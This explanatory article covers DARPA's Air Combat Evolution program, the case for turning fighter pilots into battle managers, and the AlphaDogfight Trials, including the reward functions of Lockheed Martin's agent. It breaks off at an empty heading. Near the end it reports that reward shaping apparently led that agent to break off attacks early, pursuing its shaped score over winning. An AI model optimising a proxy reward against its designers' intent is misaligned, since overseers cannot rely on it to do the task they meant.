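# DARPA's Air Combat Evolution Program and the Fighter Pilot as Battle Manager

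## What the Air Combat Evolution program set out to do

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. DARPA's contractors trained software to fly a fighter in close combat, first in simulation and then in a modified F-16. According to the program description, DARPA's *ACE*, winning such fights was a way to increase pilots' trust in combat autonomy, so that a pilot could leave the maneuvering to software and direct a group of uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

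An AI agent is the software that chooses an aircraft's maneuvers. In a simulated fight, it repeatedly receives data such as the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft and returns movements of the stick, rudder and throttle. Agents differ in how they choose those movements. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe several agents they built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a university laboratory that works largely for the US government. The simplest flew straight and level whatever its opponent did. A scripted agent followed rules based on the state of the fight. If an opponent was closing from behind, for instance, it could slow down sharply so that the opponent overshot. The most capable agent was trained with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the software fights many simulated battles and shifts toward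 the actions that earn a higher score. This agent trained against earlier versions of itself.

### Dogfights and combat at longer range

A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which each pilot maneuvers for a shot. Stillion (2015), in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, estimates that a pilot who searches the sky without a cue is unlikely to notice an approaching fighter until it is about two nautical miles (3.7 km) away. To hit a turning target with a gun, the attacker must at the same time fly in the target's plane of motion, be within range, and aim ahead of the target by the distance it will cover while the bullets are in the air. Against a Second World War fighter flying at 470 km/h and 200 meters away, this lead was as much as 30 meters. In the jet fights over Korea and Vietnam, it could reach 100 meters or more.

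Basic fighter maneuvers are the turns, climbs and dives that bring an aircraft into firing position. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the usual goal as a position behind the enemy, which the pilot reaches by balancing airspeed against altitude without overshooting. This takes all of his attention, so he gradually loses track of the other aircraft, and Stillion notes that the danger from an unseen second enemy grows the longer the fight lasts. Many of the great aces of the Second World War avoided dogfights for this reason and relied on ambush.

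Combat beyond visual range involves much less maneuvering. Radar or another sensor, often on a different aircraft, finds the opponent tens of miles away, and the pilot fires a missile. This took decades to become practical. In Vietnam the early missiles mostly missed, and crews could not reliably tell friend from enemy on a radar screen, so American pilots scored only two confirmed kills beyond visual range. By the 1991 Gulf War both problems had eased. Stillion counts 33 engagements in which coalition pilots shot down Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft. Sixteen took place beyond visual range, and just four involved significant maneuvering.

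One lopsided war is weak evidence for a general trend, because American radar aircraft located and identified the enemy first in 27 of those 33 engagements. However, Stillion's wider data also support the trend. Of 498 victory claims after the Yom Kippur War of 1973, pilots credited 440 to missiles and 30 to guns. (Pilots overclaim, and actual kills may be less than half of claims, but that should not much affect the mix of weapons.) The May 2025 battle between two modern air forces, those of India and Pakistan, also fits. It involved more than a hundred aircraft, but neither side entered the other's airspace and they exchanged missiles at up to one hundred miles, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War*, from the Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre, gives a range of about 180 km for the loss of one Indian Rafale fighter. Another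 aircraft reportedly supplied the targeting data, and the Indian pilot had less than a minute's warning.

In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the announcement that opened the program, DARPA itself wrote that dogfights should be rare in the future. New fighter pilots still learn to dogfight soon after they can take off, navigate and land. DARPA explains that the exercise is a crucible in which instructors and squadron mates find out how a pilot performs under pressure and how far they can trust him. Lockheed Martin's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) gives a plainer reason, which is that pilots must master these maneuvers before they move on to escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defenses.

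### Why the dogfight made a good test problem

DARPA proposed to treat the AI agent like a new pilot and start with the basics. The dogfight also suited software because its objective is clear, its outcome is measurable, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do next. DeMay and colleagues add that a simulated duel is practical for reinforcement learning because it runs much faster than real time, so an agent can fight many of them, and because its fixed rules are easy to turn into a score.

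Managing a wider battle is much less clear-cut than a dogfight. A commander may have to choose between protecting a tanker and pressing an attack, with no score afterward to show whether the choice was right. So the features that made the dogfight a convenient starting point also made it unlike the work that DARPA wanted to hand to the pilot. The agency's plan depended on pilots coming to trust the agent in a dogfight, and on that trust then supporting fights at longer range and with more aircraft. This was a hypothesis in 2019, and DARPA devoted part of the program to examining it.

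### Mosaic warfare

DARPA called the larger battle it had in mind mosaic warfare. Tom Burns and Dan Patt, then director and deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, coined the term, and the office presented the idea to industry in August 2017. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017) starts from concerns about cost and time. Stealth aircraft, satellites and precision weapons gave the United States less of an edge once other countries could obtain comparable technology. New systems took so long to develop that their electronics could be obsolete on delivery. An aircraft that does everything by itself is also a serious loss when an enemy shoots it down.

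The proposed remedy was a larger number of cheaper, simpler systems, some of them expendable, which commanders could combine in different ways as a battle developed. Burns compared existing weapons to puzzle pieces, which each fit in only one place, and the new systems to mosaic tiles, which can go anywhere. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) gives an example in which four F-16s face four enemy fighters. The American commander positions four inexpensive uncrewed aircraft, each with different sensors or weapons, ahead of the F-16s. The enemy must then deal with eight aircraft without knowing what each can do.

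Patt also argued that combining parts from different aircraft would create many more ways to attack. Any attack needs a sensor, a decision-maker and a weapon. Ten aircraft that each use only their own offer ten ways to attack. If any of the ten sensors could feed any of the ten decision-makers, and any of those could direct any of the ten weapons, there would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways, and losing a few parts would leave most of them open. The figure of 1,000 depends on everything being able to communicate with everything else, which was far from true. Magnuson mentions reports that the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, the F-22 and the F-35A, could not share data with each other without giving up stealth. Patt himself described coordination without perfect communications as really hard.

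ACE addressed the human role in this scheme, which was to direct the extra aircraft. DARPA proposed giving that job to a fighter pilot while an AI agent did the flying. Under the program's design, the pilot sets the overall strategy and chooses targets and weapons, and the AI works out the detailed maneuvers.

### Four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and had contractors for all of them by November 2020, when it announced the last group (DARPA, 2020). Dan Javorsek, an Air Force lieutenant colonel and later colonel with the call sign "Animal", managed the program in its first years. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron had taken over by early 2023.

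The first area covered the agents. Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI were to move from one-on-one fights to two-on-one and two-on-two fights. Before awarding these contracts, DARPA ran a preliminary contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether software could learn to dogfight and whether firms outside the defense industry would take part. Eight teams entered, and the winning agent then beat an F-16 pilot in simulation.

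The second area, trust, went to SoarTech, which makes AI and user interfaces for the military. Its partners included the Operator Performance Laboratory at the University of Iowa and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. SoarTech planned to estimate a pilot's trust from physiological signals and interactions with the system, compare that trust with what the agent could do, and make the two match. This goal is subtler than increasing trust, which DARPA usually put first, because a pilot who relies too much on a weak agent should trust it less. Tim Grayson, who had succeeded Burns as head of the office, nevertheless described the whole program as ultimately an effort to develop a protocol for teaching people to trust autonomy.

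In the third area, also known as AlphaMosaic, Dynetics and Lockheed Martin were to build a data set and a model of large air exercises to judge how well the agents and the pilots' trust in them held up in battles with many aircraft. Shephard Media's *DARPA selects Dynetics for ACE programme* reports that by the second phase Dynetics had a $2.6 million contract to develop an AI-driven system for battle management and to study how human battle managers would work with it. DARPA was therefore also paying for AI to help with strategy, which the program otherwise left to the person while the machine handled maneuver.

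The fourth area was aircraft. Calspan, a flight-research company, received $14.1 million over four years to modify up to four L-39s, small Czech-built jet trainers, according to Host's *US DARPA awards Calspan contract for Air Combat Evolution*. Johns Hopkins APL worked across several areas, building simulation environments, interfaces that connect agents to real aircraft, and its own agents, according to its *AI-Piloted Aviation*.

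### Phases and supervision

The plan had three phases: simulation, small uncrewed aircraft, and full-scale jets in 2023. Javorsek said the fights would become harder and more realistic only once pilots were confident in what the agents already did. The small aircraft, due to fly in late 2021, were meant to test whether the agents worked outside the simulator. Javorsek explained in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* that earlier software had often failed there because it relied on quirks of the simulation.

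In early 2022 DARPA asked industry to convert two F-16Ds, the two-seat version of the fighter, but the agents then flew on a different aircraft, the X-62A VISTA. This is a modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California, and its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The school's staff had long experience with experimental flight controls, and the Air Force Research Laboratory helped pay for the modifications. Using the X-62A let the program skip the small-aircraft phase and saved a year or more, according to Hefron in I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. It also meant that the first test to replace the small-drone flights took place in a jet with people aboard.

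Those people include a safety pilot, who can take control from the AI agent at any time. According to *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence* in Military & Aerospace Electronics, DARPA's request for the F-16Ds called for safety-pilot overrides and a "paddle" switch that disconnects the agent, which is why pilots call disconnecting it "paddling off".

A safety pilot is a human on the loop, which means that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. (With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for the person's decision before it acts.) The battle manager DARPA envisioned would also be on the loop for maneuvering, but would have to watch the agent while planning an attack and directing several other aircraft. This is harder than a safety pilot's job of watching the agent, so a good record with safety pilots aboard cannot by itself establish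 that the new role works.

DARPA and the Air Force started successor programs before they had a final answer. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program addresses combat beyond visual range with several aircraft and incomplete information. The Air Force's VENOM project modifies ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expects both to draw on ACE's lessons.

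### Milestones

- **August 2017:** DARPA presents mosaic warfare to industry.
- **May 2019:** DARPA announces ACE.
- **November 2019:** Eight teams meet at APL for the first AlphaDogfight event.
- **August 2020:** Heron Systems' agent beats an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation, Johns Hopkins APL reports.
- **November 2020:** DARPA names the five developers of ACE's agents.
- **February 2022:** With Phase 1 complete, DARPA seeks F-16s for full-scale flights.
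- **November 2022:** DARPA invites proposals for AIR, with $70 million planned over two phases, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022).
- **December 2022:** AI agents fly the X-62A, as DARPA (2023) announces two months later.
- **September 2023:** An AI agent flies the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot.
- **April 2024:** The agency makes those fights public in DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).
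- **May 2024:** The Secretary of the Air Force rides in the X-62A while AI agents fly it.

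## The argument that pilots should become battle managers

ACE was meant to turn fighter pilots into battle managers. DARPA described this job in announcements, on its program page and in conference slides. These documents show what the agency hoped for, but they are not evidence that pilots can do the job or would be more useful in it than they are now. DARPA's wording also changed from one document to the next, which changed what the job involved.

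### From mission manager to battle manager

The idea is older than ACE and originally concerned people who operate unmanned vehicles. Cook and Smallman, in *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*, cite a 2009 Defense Department document for the expectation that operators would go from controlling one vehicle on one mission to managing several vehicles and missions. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042*, issued in August 2018, described having each operator control several unmanned systems as desirable, "shifting the human's role from operator towards mission manager". These operators work from displays, and the department noted that they lack the direct sensory information a pilot has aboard an aircraft. It also wanted operators to be able to choose how closely to control each vehicle, from steering it themselves to leaving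 it alone.

DARPA applied this idea to fighter pilots. On May 7, 2019, Janes (2019) quoted the agency's plan to turn the pilot from "sole operator to system mission commander", in charge of several "semi-autonomous" aircraft. DARPA's announcement the next day used the term "mission battle commanders". That October, when DARPA (2019) named the teams for the AlphaDogfight Trials, it assigned "lower-order" operations to the AI and "higher-order" strategic problems to the pilot.

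The term "battle manager" appeared after the AI agent's win in August 2020. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek hoped an agent would handle the dogfight while the pilot aboard served as "a battle manager supervising multiple airborne platforms". Later descriptions were more ambitious. ASDNews' *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (2022) describes a single pilot commanding "large-scale, collaborative air warfare".

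In his conference slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) quoted the roadmap's sentence about mission managers to support putting AI into combat aircraft. That sentence was about people who control drones from a display, but it had become part of the case for changing what fighter pilots do. He also listed "where the human sits on the loop" as debatable, so the program's own manager did not think the role was settled. He called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an adversary who had it. Even if that is right, it is a reason to give pilots some kind of AI, but not necessarily AI that flies the aircraft.

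A football comparison changed meaning in a similar way. In the 2018 article on mosaic warfare, Magnuson compared a "combatant commander" to a coach who picks his players and positions them for each play. In American military usage, a combatant commander is a general or admiral responsible for a whole region or function. Halpern (2022), in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*, quotes the same words, but as DARPA's description of what fighter pilots would do. Unlike a coach on the sideline, a fighter pilot would be directing others while an opponent tried to shoot him down.

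### Three jobs under one name

A battle manager could be a pilot aboard a jet that an AI agent flies. The pilot gives up control of the jet but still feels every turn the agent makes, and may die if the agent loses the fight.

A battle manager can also be a pilot who commands other aircraft. He can still fly his own jet while agents fly the drones around it. The War Zone described this in 2021 as DARPA's plan for after ACE, when the agents would go into "loyal wingman" drones such as the Air Force's Skyborg. DARPA's program page combines the two jobs, with the pilot attending to the wider air mission while "their aircraft and teamed unmanned systems" fight.

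The third job, air battle manager, already exists. Air battle managers are Air Force officers who follow the fight on radar from a control aircraft or a ground station and direct fighters by radio. DARPA had earlier treated their workplace as separate from the pilot's. Craig Lawrence, who ran a previous DARPA program on managing air battles, asked for better interfaces for "cockpits and battle manager stations", according to Army Technology. ACE made the distinction less clear. Dynetics was to study how air battle managers would work with its AI, but Shephard Media describes the company's goal as a single pilot in command. If an AI system helps an officer at a console, that is only weak evidence that it would help a fighter pilot, who has less room for displays and may be under attack.

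Drones depend on radio links, and the Department of Defense warned that an enemy could cut them off from their operators by jamming those links. A battle manager flying nearby needs only a short link, which is generally harder to jam than one to a distant ground station. This favors putting the manager in the air near the drones, but it does not settle who should fly the manager's jet.

### AI as the second crew member

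Some fighters carry a pilot in front and a weapon systems officer behind, who handles sensors and weapons. Christopher Bassler of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, proposed AI as a "virtual second-seater" in CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, written after the AlphaDogfight Trials. Despite the name, the AI would navigate and do much of the flying, while the pilot took on more of the weapons officer's work. In time, the pilot would become a "platoon leader in the sky", directing drones and networked weapons.

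Bassler's proposal differs from ACE mainly in how pilots would become battle managers. He expected AI to enter the cockpit gradually, as driver-assistance features did in cars, and to learn from the pilot it flew with. He wanted the services to debrief the AI after each mission, as they do human crews. They would also choose pilots less for fast reactions and tolerance of high g-forces, and more for their ability to absorb information, set priorities and make decisions. Training would have to introduce command much earlier in a pilot's career.

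The main alternative to ACE's approach is to keep the pilot flying the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot with more than 2,700 flying hours, argued for this in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He proposed an AI that would identify threats, give warnings and suggest responses such as releasing countermeasures. It might briefly take control when necessary for survival, much as existing flight-control computers intervene when a pilot exceeds the aircraft's limits. Ichaso found it "difficult to imagine" a person managing an air battle as a passenger while the AI maneuvered into a firing position.

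That is an experienced pilot's judgment, and he offers no experiment to support it. But he raises practical questions that DARPA's short descriptions leave out. Fighters usually operate in groups of two or four. If AI flies some of them and people fly the rest, the pilots need to know which ones the AI is flying, and someone has to lead. He also asks what happens if the AI's best maneuver would make the pilot black out.

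A pilot can be flying an aircraft and still be unable to overrule its AI on the task the AI has been given. In December 2020 the Air Force flew a U-2 spy plane on which AI ran the radar while a pilot flew. An Air Force spokesman said the service had deliberately given the software no manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", according to Fortune (2020).

### One engagement under four arrangements

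Suppose a pilot in an F-16 and two armed drones are guarding a tanker, and two enemy fighters appear on radar 60 miles away. One drone flies out and shoots down one of them, but the other gets past it and closes in behind the F-16. At that moment a third enemy fighter appears, heading for the tanker, with only the second drone in its way. The F-16 has to turn hard or be shot down. Someone also has to decide whether the second drone should stay with the tanker or help the pilot.

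Under ACE's plan, the agent turns the F-16 while the pilot decides about the drone, pressed into his seat by a force several times his weight. A pilot who flies his own jet and commands the drones has to do both jobs in the same few seconds, and he will probably neglect the tanker. If an air battle manager directs the fight, he can decide about the drone without being shot at, provided the radio link holds. With an AI adviser, the pilot again does both jobs, but the software can point out the third enemy and recommend that the drone stay where it is.

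| Decision | AI flies the pilot's jet | Pilot flies and commands drones | Air battle manager directs | AI advises the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which enemy each aircraft takes | Pilot | Pilot | Air battle manager | Pilot, with a suggestion from the AI |
| How the F-16 turns | AI agent | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, unless the AI steps in to save the aircraft |
| When the F-16 fires | Not settled | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
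| Whether the second drone leaves the tanker | Pilot | Pilot, while dogfighting | Air battle manager | Pilot, while dogfighting, with a suggestion from the AI |

DARPA's division of labor leaves unclear whether the pilot or the machine decides when to fire. Pulling the trigger could be part of the pilot's choice of target and weapon or part of the machine's "engagement tactics". The chance for a good shot may last a second or less, so an agent that has to wait for the pilot's consent may miss it. If the agent does not wait, the pilot has less control than the word "commander" suggests.

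This example also favors ACE, because the pilot faces the dogfight and the larger decision at the same time. If the drones had stopped both enemies at long range, a pilot flying his own jet could have dealt with the third enemy in time.

### AI can do the maneuvering

DARPA's documents imply an argument with five premises. The first is that an AI agent can fly the aircraft in combat. By 2023 the program's agents had won simulated dogfights, and one had flown against a piloted F-16. Stronger support would come from repeated wins over different pilots who had time to study the agent for weaknesses. The agent would also have to rely on what its aircraft's sensors could detect. CSBA points out that the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials worked from perfect data, which no real fighter has. If an agent flew much worse with late or wrong information, that would cast serious doubt on the premise.

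ACE's version also requires the agent to win with flying gentle enough for the pilot aboard to keep working. An agent that wins by turning as tightly as the airframe allows may leave the pilot unconscious, or awake but unable to read a display. Drones don't have this limit, so the premise is easier to satisfy when the pilot commands them than when he rides in the aircraft that is dogfighting.

### Maneuvering takes attention that the wider battle needs

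This is clearly true in a dogfight, but at longer range the pilot has less maneuvering to hand over. Bassler observes that in advanced aircraft, most of the pilot's workload was already shifting from flying to using sensors and weapons. Autopilots have long handled routine flight. AI that only maneuvers would therefore free the most attention in dogfights, which DARPA itself expected to be rare.

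DARPA could reply that the dogfight was only a starting point, and that later agents would take over other work. That work might include the calculations Ichaso describes in combat beyond visual range, where someone has to keep working out distances, heights, speeds and the reach of each side's missiles very quickly. Relieving the pilot of those calculations could help a good deal, but an adviser could also do them without touching the controls.

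An experiment could settle this by having pilots do the same long-range mission twice, once flying the aircraft themselves and once with AI flying it, and measuring their workload and how quickly they notice changes elsewhere in the battle. If the results were about the same both times, handing the flying to AI would have gained little.

### Pilots will let go only if they trust the AI

Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense who pressed the Pentagon to develop such technology, told Halpern that without trust, "the human will always be watching the A.I." and deciding to take over. A pilot who does this has to follow the flying closely enough to resume it at any moment while also managing the battle.

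The Air Force had already seen how slowly this kind of trust can grow. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes the controls when a fighter is about to hit the ground. In early tests it sometimes pulled up for no reason, in what Hefron called "nuisance fly-ups". Those failures kept test pilots wary of the system for years, though it had saved at least eleven lives by early 2022.

The same system also shows that automation can be useful even when pilots distrust it, since it acts in an emergency regardless. Commanders could likewise order pilots to leave an agent switched on, or engineers could leave out the override, as on the U-2. Trust is therefore not strictly necessary for a machine to take control, but it is necessary if the pilot is to concentrate on something else, which is the benefit DARPA wanted.

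A pilot needs most of that trust before a fast fight begins. Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, gave Halpern the example of an air bag, which inflates within milliseconds and would be useless if the driver had to approve it first. A pilot supervising an agent may likewise notice a mistake only when it is too late to stop it. Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher and critic of autonomous weapons, goes further in Fortune, arguing that fighting at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless. His claim is too strong for some decisions, such as choosing a target at long range, when a pilot may have minutes to decide, but it is closer to the truth for the turns of a dogfight.

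To support the premise, a study would have to go beyond asking pilots how they feel and show that those who trust the agent more also watch and interrupt it less. The study would also need some agents that perform badly enough to need interrupting, because a pilot who ignores a bad agent has given up control but is in danger. In its roadmap, the Department of Defense had asked for tests of this kind, in which researchers vary the machine's reliability and see whether people's trust changes with it.

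### Attention freed is attention well used

A pilot who stops watching the AI might use the time to manage the battle, for example by spotting a threat to the tanker, or he might spend it working out what his drones are doing. Each additional drone adds another fuel state, set of weapons and position to track. Ichaso expects pilots who fight alongside AI-flown aircraft to have dramatically more work, and concludes that AI must help with it.

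How well a pilot can manage a battle depends largely on the displays and controls. The Department of Defense wanted tests to make sure that working with machines did not reduce people's awareness of the situation, slow their decisions or add to their mental effort. A pilot relieved of flying could still do worse in any of these ways. Cook and Smallman concluded from interviews that the tools then available did not meet the needs of existing work with unmanned systems, and were unlikely to suit the harder supervisory decisions to come. Software has surely improved since then, but they found that a bigger job needs different tools, which relieving the pilot of flying does not provide.

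A direct test of the argument would give pilots the same drones and enemies in every trial, have AI fly the pilot's own jet in half of them, and compare aircraft lost, targets protected, and time taken to respond to a surprise. Better results with AI flying would strongly support the argument. A pilot's score on an unrelated cockpit task would be much weaker evidence, because it can show that he had spare attention but not that he could use it to command the drones.

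A simpler alternative is to add a second crew member. Ichaso notes that China has shown a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter and that the Russian manufacturer Sukhoi was considering one for its Su-75. He says the reasons are unclear but suggests that a weapons officer may help as operations become more complex. If so, a crew of two might manage the battle without handing the flying to software.

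### People are better than machines at the higher task

In its documents, DARPA mostly assumes that pilots should become battle managers. The main argument for it comes from Anna Skinner, a psychologist who advised the program. She told Halpern that people can draw on experience to act reasonably when they are uncertain, and that combat is always uncertain. Someone who has never seen a particular enemy trick may still recognize that something is wrong.

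But one of DARPA's own examples of AI's progress is at least as good a reason to think software can direct a battle as to think it can dogfight. The 2019 announcement opened with a list of AI victories that included StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an army and directs all of its units. That is much more like battle management than like flying a single fighter. Javorsek's slides quoted a passage that used the same game to predict that AI would dominate people "in any structured contest between offense and defense". The best counterargument is that a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a commander may have to decide what is worth winning. This is a better reason to leave the choice of aims to people than to leave them the assignment of aircraft to targets, which looks rather like a game and which DARPA also gave to the pilot.

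In October 2019, Javorsek told DARPA that the program should show pilots and AI together achieving more "than either could achieve alone". Testing this requires comparing pilots alone, AI alone, and the two together. Without the AI-only group, a successful team would show only that AI helps pilots, when the AI might have done better without them. Ichaso considers it reasonable to think that a mixed team would lose to an enemy's unrestricted AI. If so, DARPA would need a different reason for keeping the pilot in charge, such as the need for a person to answer for the use of force.

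## AI against AI and against a pilot in simulation

The AlphaDogfight Trials were the program's first test of whether software could win a dogfight. They ran from September 2019 to August 2020, with no prize money from DARPA. Eight teams, ranging in size from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, each built an AI agent to fight one-on-one in simulation, using only guns.

The teams used a simulator that APL had built around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. In the first two rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, their agents fought opponents written by APL. The agents flew simulated F-15s in the first round and F-16s after that, according to Trevithick's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020). A week before the first round, the agents from Heron Systems, a company of 30 people, were "not very good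 at flying at all", team co-leader Ben Bell said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). By January, the leading agents' flying resembled basic fighter maneuvers, according to DeMay and colleagues.

Because of the pandemic, the final took place as a live broadcast from APL on August 18–20, 2020, instead of in Las Vegas. Following the schedule in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), each agent fought five APL opponents on the first day and the other teams' agents on the second. On the third day, the top four agents met in knockout matches of 20 fights. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and then Lockheed 16–4.

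Heron's agent then fought "Banger", an F-16 pilot in the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The agent won all five fights, and Banger never hit it.

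### The simulated gun

Much of this result depends on how the simulated gun worked. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, in which Lockheed's team describes its agent, gives the rules. An aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extends from the attacker's nose. The damage per second, $D$, depends on the distance $d$ in feet:

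$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

The rate is 1 at 500 feet, one half at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft loses if damage reduces its health to zero or if it drops below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft loses within 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, describes this weapon as essentially a laser beam. An agent only had to point its nose straight at the enemy, whereas a pilot with a real gun has to aim ahead of a turning target. The formula also has no term for ammunition, so a brief shot from far away carried no penalty.

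### How an agent learns to fight

Reinforcement learning treats a dogfight as a long series of small decisions. At each step, the agent receives data, called the state, and chooses control settings, called the action. The simulator then calculates what happens next and returns a number called the reward.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy in Lockheed's agent was a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changed those numbers to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

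The benefit of a good turn may not appear until several seconds later, so training adds up rewards over time. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, $\gamma$, once for every step of delay. Lockheed set $\gamma$ at 0.99. With 50 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for about 8 percent.

Dogfights are hard to learn this way because the simulator rewards only damage. An untrained agent that moves the controls at random will almost never point its nose within one degree of the enemy, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Engineers can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for useful steps such as turning toward the enemy. They can also use curriculum learning, which starts the agent on easier fights. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping can encourage unintended behavior, and that it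 limits what the agent can discover because the designer has already specified part of the solution. APL used a curriculum for its own best agent, while Lockheed relied heavily on shaping.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed trained three policies and a selector that switched between them. The control-zone policy tries to reach the area behind the enemy where the enemy cannot shake it off. The aggressive shooter takes close shots that do the most damage, even if they expose it to a counterattack. The conservative shooter gives equal value to hits across most of the gun's range and tries harder to avoid distant shots from the enemy.

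Each policy could fly a whole fight by itself, sending commands 50 times a second. The selector chose which one flew, updating its choice 10 times a second. The engineers trained the three policies for up to a month, froze them, and then trained the selector for up to a week. The selector had the same discount factor as the policies but took steps five times as long, so a reward five seconds away still counted for about 60 percent of its full value. The selector therefore gave more weight than the policies did to the later course of the fight.

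What made the policies different was mainly their rewards, which the engineers worked out with advice from pilots:

| Reward or penalty | Control zone | Both shooters | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for pointing at the enemy from behind him, penalty for the reverse | Yes | No | No |
| Reward for closing in from behind, penalty for letting the enemy do so | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for following closer than about 800 feet | Yes | No | No |
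| Penalty for pointing away from the enemy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for hitting the enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for taking hits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for flying below about 1,300 feet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shooters' rewards did not depend on being behind the enemy, so they learned to attack from any side, including head-on. Their penalty for pointing away was

$$r = -\left(\frac{\theta}{180}\right)^{4/9}$$

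where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the enemy. Because the exponent is less than one, small errors cost a lot. Correcting the last degree of error improves the score by about 0.10, as much as turning from 120 degrees off target to 90. This encouraged very precise aim.

Lockheed trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, a method that rewards an agent for keeping its options open as well as for doing well. It gives each policy a score:

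$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(r_t + \alpha H_t\right)\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest score. The sum runs over all time steps $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward at each step. $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy at that step, which measures how unpredictable its choice of action is, and $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the fights the agent would have if it followed the policy. Lockheed's paper states the same goal in fuller notation and also leaves out the discount factor for simplicity.

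Suppose turning left and turning right each earn a reward of 1. A policy that always turns left scores 1. One that picks each turn half the time scores 1 + 0.69$\alpha$, since the entropy of an even choice between two options is about 0.69. The second policy keeps trying both turns, so it is more likely to discover that one of them works better against a new opponent.

The "actor" in the method's name is the policy, and the "critic" is another network that estimates how much total reward will follow an action. Each update should bring the critic's estimates closer to the actual rewards, and it shifts the actor toward actions with high estimates.

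Lockheed's agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder opponents, including earlier versions of itself, and matched it more often with those it had trouble beating.

The engineers also found that identical networks gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, varying by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences could add up until the agent lost a fight it would otherwise have won. The engineers solved this by cutting off the later decimal places. Errors from real sensors would be much larger, and the agent had never trained with any.

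### Why Lockheed lost to Heron

In the final against Heron, Lockheed's agent hit its opponent slightly more often, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. It usually lost in the first head-on exchange, leaving Heron's aircraft almost out of health. When it survived that exchange, it generally got into the better position.

Lockheed's engineers reported that their agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and start positioning itself for the next exchange, while Heron's kept shooting. They suspected a training shortcut. They had multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten to make fights last longer, which may have trained the agent to act as if it had more time than it did. They had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's inputs, so it could not detect when a little more damage would win.

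The published reward formulas suggest another cause. The reward for a hit fell to about 2 percent of its full value at 800 feet, although the simulated gun still did 88 percent of its maximum damage at that distance. The penalty for taking a hit stayed close to full strength down to about 500 feet. An agent trained on these rewards should learn to break off at 800 feet. In a head-on pass at constant speed, almost a quarter of the possible damage comes between 800 and 500 feet, which could easily have decided fights this close. If this explanation is right, Lockheed's loss illustrates the reward-shaping risk that DeMay and colleagues describe.

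### Heron's agent

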